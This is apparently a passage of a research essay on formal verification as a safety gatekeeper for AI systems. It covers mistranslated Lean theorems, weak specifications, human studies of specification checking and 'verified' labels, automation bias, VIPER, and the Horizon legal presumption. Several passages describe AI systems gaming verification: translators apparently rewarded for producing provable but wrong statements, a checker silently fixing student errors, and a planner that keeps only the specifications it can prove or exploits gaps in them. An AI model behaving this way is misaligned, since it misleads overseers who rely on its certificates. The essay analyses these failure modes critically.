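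One of those errors was a convincing mistranslation. The textbook states that if a non-empty set of matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks the same, but Lean's mathematical library gives every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no real inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. One of the three human reviewers gave this translation ten out of ten, as did one of the AI judges. The mistake made the theorem false, so failed attempts to prove it could have raised suspicion, but they wouldn't reveal a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove.

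Cornish and colleagues looked for mistakes of that kind. They took 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning, altered each one to make it wrong, and counted how often a translator turned the wrong step into a theorem that a prover could prove. All four specialised translators did this often, and the one best at translating correct steps did so most often on the harder mathematics. Its training had probably rewarded it for producing provable statements. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no special training in translation, did it much less.

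The pattern also appears with real students' mistakes. In *LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system that checks students' proofs, experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One common cause was that the system corrected a student's small slip, such as a missing matrix operation, without being asked. Repairing errors before checking them makes a checker less reliable on the incorrect steps it is meant to catch.

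Newer models seem to be much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same 227 statements without any tools, and over 94% of each model's translations compiled. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 of the two models' translations, but a closer review found real errors in only four. This evidence is limited because Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, nobody checked the translations that the judge had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, an error rate measured on models from 2025 is a poor guide to those of late 2026.

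### Where cheap proofs leave the work

When a proof took experts years, they rarely spent that time on a trivial statement. Keles notes that when researchers called a system verified, readers used to assume the property was substantial, because the researchers' reputations depended on it. Now that an AI can produce a proof overnight, a proof is much weaker evidence that anybody thought the statement worth proving.

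Writing specifications has not become easier as quickly as writing proofs. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks of expert work to specify 164 short routines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, list what someone has to decide before proving anything about a queue that several programs share: whether the property is memory safety or the order in which items come out, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations other programs can interrupt. They conclude that easier proofs have moved the bottleneck to specification and modelling. Their company sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Ammann reached much the same one in ARIA's 2026 thesis.

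When proof search takes little effort, the specifications that get proved can also be worse on average than those drafted. Suppose an AI drafts many specifications for a system, and one in ten is too weak. It finds proofs for 90% of the weak ones, which are easy to satisfy, and for 20% of the others. A third of the proved specifications are then weak, compared with a tenth of the drafts. Even if the verifier checks every proof correctly, an AI that keeps whichever draft it can prove favors weak specifications.

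Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages and try again. The number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number that the judges accepted nearly tripled, from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and failed the judges' test rose from 9 to 76. A user who accepted every translation that compiled would have gone from being wrong about one time in six to more than one time in three.

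The simplest protection for a gatekeeper is to finalize the specification before the search for a proof begins and to prevent the system that needs the proof from changing it. This removes the selection effect, but any original error remains, and a planner can keep searching for plans that exploit a gap in the specification.

### Whether harm can be specified like sorting

Specifications of sorting still go wrong, as the empty-list example shows, even though everyone agrees what a sorted list is, and harm to people is harder to specify. Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can define precisely what the engine should do, but nobody has a formula for a good seat. He argues that correctness gets harder to define the closer software comes to its users, though people can always state some of the properties it should have.

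The case for specifying harm starts from those partial properties. A specification of sorting has to be exactly right, because a routine that sorts only most lists is no use, but a specification of harm can be too broad and still work. If it forbids everything harmful and some harmless things as well, the gatekeeper rejects some good plans, but every plan it certifies is still safe in the intended sense. Some harms also have measurable signs, such as voltage, temperature, radiation dose or hours without power. Accident reports can supply test cases, as contestants' attacks did for Agarwal and colleagues. For example, a definition of blackout that excludes a past blackout is plainly wrong.

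But a broad specification can also harm people. Suppose the engineers worry about a patient on a home ventilator and redefine a blackout as any loss of supply to any home. Local faults cut off a few homes somewhere almost every day, so no plan could pass, and the grid would run permanently on its expensive backup. Some households would then heat their homes less to pay the bills, a harm the specification doesn't mention. If the engineers go back to 100,000 homes, a local fault that cuts off the patient doesn't count as a blackout. Unlike specifying how to sort a list, choosing the number means deciding whose harm matters and how much, and people who agree on every fact about the grid can still disagree about that.

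Past accidents are also a limited source of tests, because they include only harms that have happened and that somebody recorded. A capable AI planner may find ways to cause harm that no accident report describes, such as the rotating cuts on the winter evening.

The argument for specification is convincing when a harm can be physically measured and people have already agreed on a limit, as they have for many hazards in aviation and nuclear power. A certificate against a precisely defined loss of supply is useful even though it doesn't cover effects on the patient. The argument is much weaker for harms such as manipulation, unfairness or a gradual loss of control over decisions, which have no agreed measure. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to settle what the specification should say, which suits a disagreement about values. But a vote on the limit doesn't show that the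 formula means what the voters intended, and few of them could read it.

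## What people do with formal verdicts in experiments

If voters can't read a formal definition of harm, someone else has to read it and notice what it permits. Dalrymple and colleagues assume this will happen when they argue that written assumptions let a regulator object to a bad one. Several experiments have tested whether people who read a specification notice its faults. Others have tested whether people who never see the specification trust a product more when its maker calls it "formally verified".

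### Judging whether a set of rules is safe

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the common claim in robotics that people can tell how a robot will behave by reading its rules in a formal logic. They used signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. A rule might require the robot to stay two squares from any opponent at every step, or to reach some square at least once in the first 20 steps.

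The 62 participants looked at maps for a game of capture the flag. A blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Participants read the blue robot's rules and decided whether a robot that obeyed them would always win. They could answer that the rules guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy the rules, or that some plan could satisfy the rules and still lose.

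Suppose the rules tell the robot to keep away from red and to reach the flag within 20 steps. A robot can obey both rules and still lose, by picking up the flag and never taking it home. To answer correctly, the reader has to look for such a case, even though it's easy to imagine a robot that obeys both rules and wins.

Participants got 13.6 of 30 cases right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have got about 50% right.

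Participants usually recognised good rules as good, but more often than not they misjudged rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Approving bad rules is the dangerous kind of error in a safety check, because the check exists to catch them.

Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 people the researchers classed as familiar with formal methods did somewhat better than the others, but they were very confident whether or not they were right.

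Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result, because participants did about equally well with rules shown as formulas, in English and as decision trees, though they preferred the English. The rules were also short. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they came to no more than a paragraph of text, far less than in any real system. In a search of papers from 2012 to 2022, he and his colleagues found 25 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

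The experiment differs greatly from a real safety review. Participants were new to the task, worked alone and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. An engineer who reviews a grid's specification may have weeks to work, colleagues to help, and software that searches for cases the rules should have excluded. Siu and colleagues don't claim to predict how well people check real robots.

### Asking people to show their working

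Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT defence research centre where Siu works, ran a follow-up that tried to teach people to check better. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 people for a similar game with only two possible answers, that the rules guaranteed a win or that they didn't. One group just answered. Two other groups first had to draw paths for the robot that obeyed the rules: three winning paths before calling the rules valid, or one losing path before calling them invalid. For one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rules.

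Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. People who only answered got 62%, while those who drew paths got 66% without feedback and 67% with it. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. The figures leave out eight people who gave up. The 65% is not an improvement on the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers is right half the time.

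When the rules did allow a loss, people who got the answer wrong were more likely than people who got it right to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to draw three winning paths, but then concluded that every path wins. One losing path would have shown that a loss was possible, which no number of winning paths could rule out. Asking for three wins may have encouraged the mistake, and Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise could have drawn people's attention to only some of the possible paths.

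One participant had a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged". Testers think this way. Hurley and colleagues suggest that lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants might do this better than experts in logic, because their work involves finding cases that a rule fails to cover, but nobody has yet tested this suggestion.

In the 2024 follow-up, unlike the 2023 experiment, whether the rules were valid made no significant difference to accuracy. But the follow-up analysed fewer than 500 judgements, compared with the 1,860 collected in 2023, so it could have missed a real bias towards accepting bad rules. The 2023 participants may also have looked worse at recognising bad rules than they were, because they had to choose between two kinds of "invalid". The evidence that people check short specifications badly is fairly strong, but the evidence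 that they lean towards approval comes mainly from one experiment.

### Misreading the logic itself

Some mistakes come from the specification language. Linear temporal logic, an older relative of signal temporal logic, describes the order of events without clock times. Engineers have used it for decades to specify software and hardware. Ben Greenman and his colleagues began to study how people understand it after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing it at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed.

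Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) gave questions to three classes of students on a university logic course and to 29 researchers, most of whom worked on formal methods. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. They made the most errors when writing formulas, which is what a specification's author has to do. The researchers and students made similar errors.

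The word "until" shows how such errors can arise. In everyday English, "the backup generator runs until mains power returns" doesn't promise that the power will return, but the corresponding formula in linear temporal logic is true only if it does. So someone who includes that formula in a grid model's assumptions has assumed that every outage ends. According to Siu and colleagues' summary of the results, people misunderstood "until" and "eventually", and sometimes dropped the operators for "always" and "eventually" or added them by accident.

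Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the answers about sequences of events. People did better on these than in capture the flag, which makes sense because checking one sequence is easier than checking every sequence the rules allow. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every group except the 11 students judging sequences that broke the formula. This weakly supports the idea that people find it harder to notice violations than to confirm matches.

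Siu and colleagues also describe earlier work on Z, another specification language. In the 1990s, Rick Vinter and his colleagues found that trained computer scientists sometimes used shortcuts from ordinary conversation when reasoning about Z, especially if the specification mentioned real-world things, as one about blackouts and hospitals would. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. In a later study, students on a specification course interpreted 89% of symbols correctly but only 63% of incomplete operations.

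### Checking one step at a time

The most encouraging evidence on checking comes from *LeanSide*, which turns students' proofs into Lean, checks them, and translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics. Twenty-three linear algebra students each used it for 90 minutes. They could compare what they had written with what the system had checked, without reading Lean.

The students agreed with experts on 87% of the steps that the system had translated faithfully and 83% of those it had not, so they missed roughly one mistranslation in six. These misses usually happened when the system had proved the wrong statement and marked the step green, because the students looked at the steps with error messages first.

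When students doubted a proof, a "verified" mark on the whole proof did not immediately make them more confident. One participant, who had rated their confidence in a proof at two out of five, called the verdict "surprising". Students became more confident when they went through the steps and saw that each one meant what they had intended. Some then trusted the result a great deal.

Twenty of the 23 participants found it useful to know that there was code behind the feedback, but said they learned nothing extra from reading it. One said he trusted the system more because of the code, though he admitted he hadn't learned much from it. The other three learned something from the English comments in the code. Two of them found problems that the green marks had hidden. One learned that a verified step was true only because both sides equaled zero, and the other found that the prover had used the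 final conclusion to justify a step leading to it.

The study had no comparison group, and the students had volunteered. They were also well placed to check, since each had written the original argument and knew what it meant. A grid operator did not write the specification and may have no clear idea what a given line was meant to say. So the study shows that people can check a formal system's interpretation of their own words fairly well, but it doesn't show that they can do the same for someone else's words.

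### What the word "verified" changes

Most people who rely on a formal guarantee will never look at the specification. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the label alone. They gave 520 people recruited online in Germany an imaginary inheritance of €100,000 and asked how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest for them. (The sum is €10,000 in the abstract but €100,000 in the method and results.)

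The adviser was either an AI called FinBot or a human called Holger Müller. One group received no information about how FinBot had been checked. Another read that TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know from car safety tests, had certified its processes. A third read that FinBot was mathematically verified and that "its correct functioning has been formally proven". The human adviser had a certificate from a chamber of commerce.

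| Adviser | Average trust (out of 5) | Mean invested | Median invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no label | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The labels had no significant effect on trust, mistrust or how dependable people thought FinBot was. Tausch and colleagues suggest that the verified label may have affected people's investments without them realising it. But individual investments varied enormously, and the differences between the three versions of FinBot could easily be due to chance. Judging by the published averages and their spread, the verified label could have led people to invest anything from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. The median is also unreliable because people favoured round numbers like €50,000 and €80,000, so a few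 participants choosing differently could move it a long way.

The description of the verified adviser makes the flat trust ratings more striking. The design called for a proof that FinBot respected the client's risk preferences and investment goals, but the text promised "formal guarantees for its correct functioning", which is much broader. If the word "proven" easily caused overtrust, this wording should have produced it. (Each description also said what the certificate or proof did not ensure, which may have reduced the effect.)

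The verified label raised one rating, how clearly people felt they understood how FinBot worked and what its limits were. The average was 3.30 out of 5 with the label and 2.95 without one. Nobody tested whether they understood it better, and a single paragraph can't have taught them much.

Half the participants then read that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Both groups read that the market as well as the strategy had caused the result. Even so, those who read about a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, against 3.42 for those who read about a loss. That is a very large effect, although a proof that FinBot respects its clients' preferences is as good after five bad years as after five good ones. Grid operators may react to a run of quiet months in the same way, even when, as earlier arithmetic showed, those months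 provide almost no evidence about whether the model is right.

The money was imaginary, and participants earned the same whatever they chose, so they had little reason to read the label closely. The results are good evidence that a paragraph about verification doesn't greatly change the attitudes of consumers with nothing at stake, but much weaker evidence about people who are accountable for the outcome.

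### What people say about proofs and seals

People say they want verified products. Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, surveyed 200 people. They found that 86.5% agreed they would be more willing to use a password manager if it were "mathematically correct", and one explained that "mathematics doesn't lie". But 76.5% also said they would be more willing if the "Password Manager Security Group" had certified it. The researchers had invented that group to see whether people would agree with anything that sounded good.

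Their pilot study is more worrying. Ten people used a password manager that marked the features formal methods could verify with a green icon. Three of them thought the whole product was verified, and one explained that the icon had appeared in several places. Ten people are too few to estimate how common this mistake is, but it is plausible. The specialist who attacked lean-zip also blurred the boundary between verified and unverified parts when he described what he had tested.

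Seals on online shops have caused a similar misunderstanding. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which the WebTrust seal raised shoppers' expectations about the quality of the products, although it covered only the shop's business and security practices. Some other studies found that web seals increased trust, while others found no effect. In an experiment on AI labels that Wischnewski and colleagues published in 2024, people rated formal verification as more important than transparency or information about training data, but a seal for it didn't raise their trust.

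Ratings can also change while decisions stay the same. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge situations involving AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but didn't significantly change how people judged the situations.

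*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people interacted with an AI that tended to flatter its users, and some of them saw a label warning of this. The stronger warnings made people trust the AI slightly less and see it as less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. If formal verdicts work the same way, a notice that "this proof depends on assumptions" might make operators express more doubt without making them check anything.

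In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to shape people's trust in machines, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) recommend trying to influence what users do rather than how much trust they report. They cite research in which feedback on a system's performance raised people's stated trust without a matching change in behaviour. They also distinguish "hard" assurances, such as formal verification, which show whether a system meets its design, from "soft" ones, which aim to affect the user's trust. The word "verified" on a product uses a hard assurance to influence trust, but nobody has designed it for that purpose.

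### Following bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

A gatekeeper's operator has to act on a recommendation every evening, so research on automation bias is closer to her situation than research on how people read labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

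Some of the largest effects come from breast screening. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The rating was deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. When it was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

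Screening also provides evidence about oversights. Some software marks areas of a scan for closer inspection, and when its marks were wrong, readers missed cancers they had found without it, presumably because they assumed unmarked areas were safe. A gatekeeper's "safe" verdict could cause both kinds of error. An operator who has noticed the frozen thermometer might approve the plan anyway because the gatekeeper certified it, and one who hasn't might never open the weather page because nothing prompted her to.

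Other experiments have found smaller effects. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias, defined strictly as errors people would be unlikely to make without the AI, occurred about 7% of the time. These errors were not more frequent under time pressure, perhaps because there were too few cases to detect an increase, but time pressure did pull people's answers closer to the AI's wrong ones.

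*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which harm was even rarer. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from an AI, and 12 of them (0.2%) counted as harm from adopting a wrong answer. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those cases, so about one in ten of its wrong answers did harm. The second rate is the one that matters for a gatekeeper, whose errors may be rare but very serious.

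Wrong advice did modest harm in some of these studies and severe harm in others. Several studies in the mammography review report that automation bias grows as checking becomes harder, which is one likely reason for the difference. A pathologist can look at the slide again, but an operator who wants to check whether a grid model covers tomorrow's weather would need data she may not have and training she probably lacks. The more severe results may therefore be the better guide to her behaviour.

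Agreement can also mislead. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which AI advice sometimes matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, and the pathologist then became more attached to that estimate. The researchers called this "false confirmation". The same could happen to engineers who believe that power stations fail independently if they receive a certificate whose world model assumes this. The certificate would seem to support their belief, although the verifier had taken that belief as an input.

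The same professionals also ignore good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which doctors did not reason significantly better about diagnoses with access to GPT-4 than with ordinary reference sources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Explanations do not reliably correct either error. In one study, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them pictures of what had influenced the AI did not remove the effect. In another, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, though some of the explanations contained mistakes.

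### Why the findings seem to conflict

Consumers in these experiments hardly responded to the word "verified", while people who inspected specifications approved too many bad ones and professionals often followed wrong advice. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. The robo-adviser study measured how much a label adds to the trust people already have in a recommendation. That trust was substantial, since people on average handed over more than half of an inheritance to a FinBot that came with no assurance. Someone who trusts a proven adviser and an unproven one equally may be overtrusting the unproven one, undertrusting the proven one, or both.

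One study of doctors fits this reading well. *Source-Dependent Deference* reports that humans wrote all the advice in the study, but the researchers presented some of it as coming from an AI. Doctors did worse when the advice was wrong, whatever its supposed source. People might therefore overtrust a gatekeeper's verdict largely because it is a verdict, and a proof behind it might add little to that overtrust.

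That conclusion may not hold for professionals. Most consumers don't know what a formal proof is, so the word can't influence them much. Engineers do know, and "proved" could give them a stronger reason to stop checking than "tested" would. They also know more about the limits of proofs, which should make them more careful. The closest available evidence comes from the experts in the capture-the-flag experiment, and it doesn't show that extra knowledge brings much extra caution. They were only slightly better than non-experts at finding bad rules, and no less confident when they missed them. But there were only 13 experts, and they were judging rules rather than deciding whether to rely on a certificate.

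None of these experiments gave a formal certificate to a regulator, manager or engineer deciding whether to deploy a system. Tausch and colleagues suggest studying professional buyers next, such as those who buy robo-advisers for banks. Until someone does, we can only infer by analogy how formal verdicts affect the people whose decisions matter most.

### An experiment with people who act on certificates

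The missing experiment could use a simulated control room. Each participant would handle 40 days of dispatch plans and decide whether to approve each plan, pay for extra reserve or reject it. She would start with a sum of money, lose a little of it whenever she bought reserve, and lose a lot in a blackout. Everyone would see the same plans, but with different information:

- no verdict, only the plan and the data behind it;
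- a note that the plan survived three million simulated days;
- a note that a gatekeeper has proved the plan safe;
- the same note about the proof, with its main assumptions listed beside it.

The first 30 plans would be sound and uneventful, to give trust time to build. The frozen thermometer would appear on day 31, and anyone could spot it by opening the weather page. The plan for day 36 would include the rotating 55-minute power cuts that the specification doesn't rule out. Participants would learn the results of the last ten days only at the end, so that a blackout on day 31 couldn't affect what they did on day 36.

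The software would record whether each person opened the weather page and what they then decided. This would separate people who never looked from those who saw the fault and approved the plan anyway. The group without a verdict would show how many people find the faults unaided.

The experiment should also measure overtrust against a correct answer. Participants could receive the figures behind the earlier estimate of 101 in a million per day and work out the risk themselves. Someone who answers one in a million has mistaken the certified figure for the real risk, and someone who answers one in a hundred has given the proof no weight.

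About 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who approve a faulty plan. Four groups would require 400 professionals, and few countries could spare 400 grid operators for half a day. Software engineers would be easier to recruit. They could review code labelled "formally verified" whose proof doesn't cover the module that opens untrusted files. A smaller study of operators and regulators could then test whether the results carry over.

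If people who see "proved" miss more faults than people who see "tested", the proof itself causes overtrust. If both groups miss the same number, and more than the group without a verdict, any favorable verdict causes it. The fourth group is the most relevant to gatekeepers. If listing the assumptions doesn't help professionals catch the frozen thermometer, the list is much less useful than Dalrymple and colleagues hope. The simulator would probably understate how often people defer, since participants don't have to explain to an employer or a court why they overrode a certificate.

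## How organisations and the law come to treat a certificate as settled

Unlike a volunteer in a simulator, a working grid operator who overrides a certified plan has to explain why to her manager, and if the power fails there will be an inquiry. The verdict also reaches her through several people. Engineers run the verifier, a vendor describes the result to customers, a manager buys the system, and a regulator decides what the purchase counts for. The guarantee's conditions can be lost at any step, and the law can attach consequences to the version that remains.

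### How VIPER came to be sold as a proved chip

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a fault could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* that VIPER was appealing because microprocessors are too complex to test exhaustively, so the buyer of an ordinary chip could never be sure that its design had no hidden fault. VIPER's developers set out to specify mathematically how the chip should behave and to prove that the detailed design met that specification.

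They described the chip at several levels. The top level stated what each instruction should do, and the bottom level listed the logic gates that a manufacturer would build. A complete proof had to show that each description agreed with the one above it. In *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (1987), Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a theorem prover to prove that the first two levels were equivalent. She then worked on the next level, a diagram of the chip's main blocks, while RSRE staff compared the blocks with the gates by other methods, including systematic simulation.

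The published claims were broader than this. In *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor*, Cullyer and Pygott (1987) wrote that the developers had used formal mathematical methods to prove that the gate-level design conformed to the top-level specification. In *Dependable systems using 'VIPER'*, Kershaw (1989), who led the project, claimed "a complete chain of proof" between the gates and the specification.

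In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, published the same year, Cohn credited VIPER's designers with planning from the start to verify it. Much as Fetzer had argued about programs, she pointed out that a proof can't cover the physical chip or the designers' intentions, and she warned against letting the word "verified" create a false sense of security. In 1990 American reviewers reported that machine-assisted proofs connected some of the levels, but that nobody had completed the formal verification.

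By then the chip was on the market. The ministry had licensed VIPER to a British company, Charter Technologies, and buyers understood that they were getting a mathematically proved design. One buyer, Teknis International Railroad Systems of Adelaide, was using VIPER to control signals and level crossings for the Australian National Railway Commission. In July 1990, according to a press report that Windley (1990) forwarded to other researchers, Teknis wanted assurances that the chip could meet the claims made about it, and threatened to sue the ministry and Charter for misrepresentation.

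Charter sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation (MacKenzie, *The fangs of the VIPER*). An English judge might have had to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof, but Charter went into liquidation before the case reached trial. In June 1991, when the MP Tam Dalyell asked about the ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability, the minister had nothing to add to an earlier answer (Hansard, 1991).

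MacKenzie's history shows that people disagreed in good faith about what a proof is, so dishonest selling doesn't explain the whole dispute. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, objected to reserving the word "proof" for machine-checked logic, since most of mathematics would then count as unproved. On a looser standard, RSRE's mixture of theorem proving and simulation might count as proof. A railway engineer in Adelaide who read that the design was proved couldn't tell which standard the writer had in mind. The dispute didn't depend on anyone finding a fault in the chip, which may have been very good.

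Today a buyer could rerun the proof and would immediately find a missing link between two levels. But even a complete chain of proof from instructions to gates would not have helped Teknis judge whether the specification suited a level crossing.

### The presumption that computers work

Teknis and Charter were companies with lawyers. A criminal defendant can have far fewer resources to challenge a computer's output, and the law can favour that output.

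Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document as evidence in an English or Welsh criminal court had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. They had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault hadn't affected the document (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by wrong data being entered.

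Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. If the defence can show that the software may have been malfunctioning, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. The ministry summarises the rule as the computer always being right unless someone can show it is not.

At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a branch short of money, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters itself for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds. In 2019 the High Court found that software faults could make Horizon show shortfalls that didn't exist. These faults weren't immediately obvious, and they weren't typing errors. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the convictions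 in May 2024. By the end of September 2026 the government had paid about £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, many of whom had lost money without being prosecuted, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

Probable Futures, a research project that answered the ministry's call for evidence, argues that subpostmasters could not prove their innocence because they could not rebut the presumption. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says they also lacked the computing and forensic accounting skills to find the faults. Even without the presumption, defendants would have lacked the best evidence, because they didn't see the log of known errors that Fujitsu kept.

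There are two reasons for caution, though. According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, written by a journalist who has followed the affair closely, nobody is known to have quoted the presumption in any case against a subpostmaster. The Post Office also obtained convictions in the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, using figures from Capture, an earlier program in some branches that was also faulty. Section 69 required somebody to state that the computer was working, but such a statement is only as reliable as that person's knowledge of the computer.

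When the Court of Appeal cleared 39 subpostmasters in 2021, it emphasised the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose what it knew. That seems the right emphasis. The legal presumption that computers work properly made those failures easier to get away with, even if nobody mentioned it, because prosecutors did not have to begin by showing that Horizon worked.

Reform has been slow. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing section 69 back, arguing that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases. She withdrew the amendment after the minister hinted at a different approach (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). By March the government planned to use the rules of criminal procedure instead. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that this would leave the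 presumption in place, in a debate also reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* included possible rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence. But the Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the relevant part. The presumption therefore remains in place after a call for evidence, an amendment and a new set of rules.

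A gatekeeper's verdict would be software-generated evidence, the category the ministry has been considering for reform. After a blackout, a court could presume that the gatekeeper had been working correctly. With a checked proof, that presumption would almost certainly be true, but it covers only the calculation. A jury could easily move from "the computer was working" to "the plan was safe" without anyone mentioning the world model.

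### Standards in Europe and audits in California

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those used as safety components in the supply of electricity, on matters such as risk management, accuracy and robustness. The requirements are general, so European standards bodies are responsible for turning them into detailed technical standards. Under Article 40, if a system conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, the authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. For AI systems used in electricity supply, the manufacturer normally assesses conformity itself.

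Because of the presumption, a manufacturer that follows the standard doesn't have to show from first principles that its system is robust enough, and an authority that disagrees has to find the evidence. If it does, Article 82 allows it to demand changes to a dangerous system even when the system complies fully with the Act, and it can report that the standard itself is at fault.

A proof could count towards legal conformity only through a standard that accepts proofs. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), already covers using formal methods to assess how robust neural networks are. If the EU listed a similar standard, and a manufacturer proved that small errors in sensor readings never change its controller's decisions, the proof would count. An inspector would see a declaration of conformity, and might have to read a long way into the file to discover that the proof assumes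 readings are never off by more than two degrees. A thermometer that has been stuck on the same reading for two days could be off by ten degrees.

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates "independent verification organizations", a name that suggests more than the law provides (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026, reproduces the signed text). By the start of 2028, a state agency has to set criteria for designating these organisations, which will assess the risks of AI systems. They may accept payment from the companies they assess, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary, and the signed text doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

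If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can weigh the audit with everything else, but it doesn't have to presume anything from it, and an audited developer gets no immunity. Early drafts would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, but the legislature dropped that provision. The text also disclaims any state endorsement of a system.

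The English presumption is about whether a computer was working, the European one is about conformity with standards, and the Californian clause is about audits. None of them specifically concerns formal proofs or requires a court or regulator to treat a gatekeeper's certificate as settled, but they are the routes by which a certificate would most likely acquire legal force. They differ a lot in strength, and some regulators have gone further than any of them. Financial authorities, for example, wrote credit ratings into their rules.

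### Who gets the blame

A rule can leave decision-makers free to disagree with a certificate but make it riskier for them to do so. In Delaware, for example, where many large American firms are incorporated, company law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report, as long as they chose the expert with reasonable care and reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence. Directors who reject such a report have to defend themselves with the general argument that they used their business judgement.

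The grid example shows how this could change behaviour. On the night of the frozen thermometer, the operator's estimate of the blackout risk had risen to about 900 in a million. If a blackout would cost the country £1 billion, the expected loss is £900,000, so she ought to buy extra reserve if it would remove that risk for £100,000.

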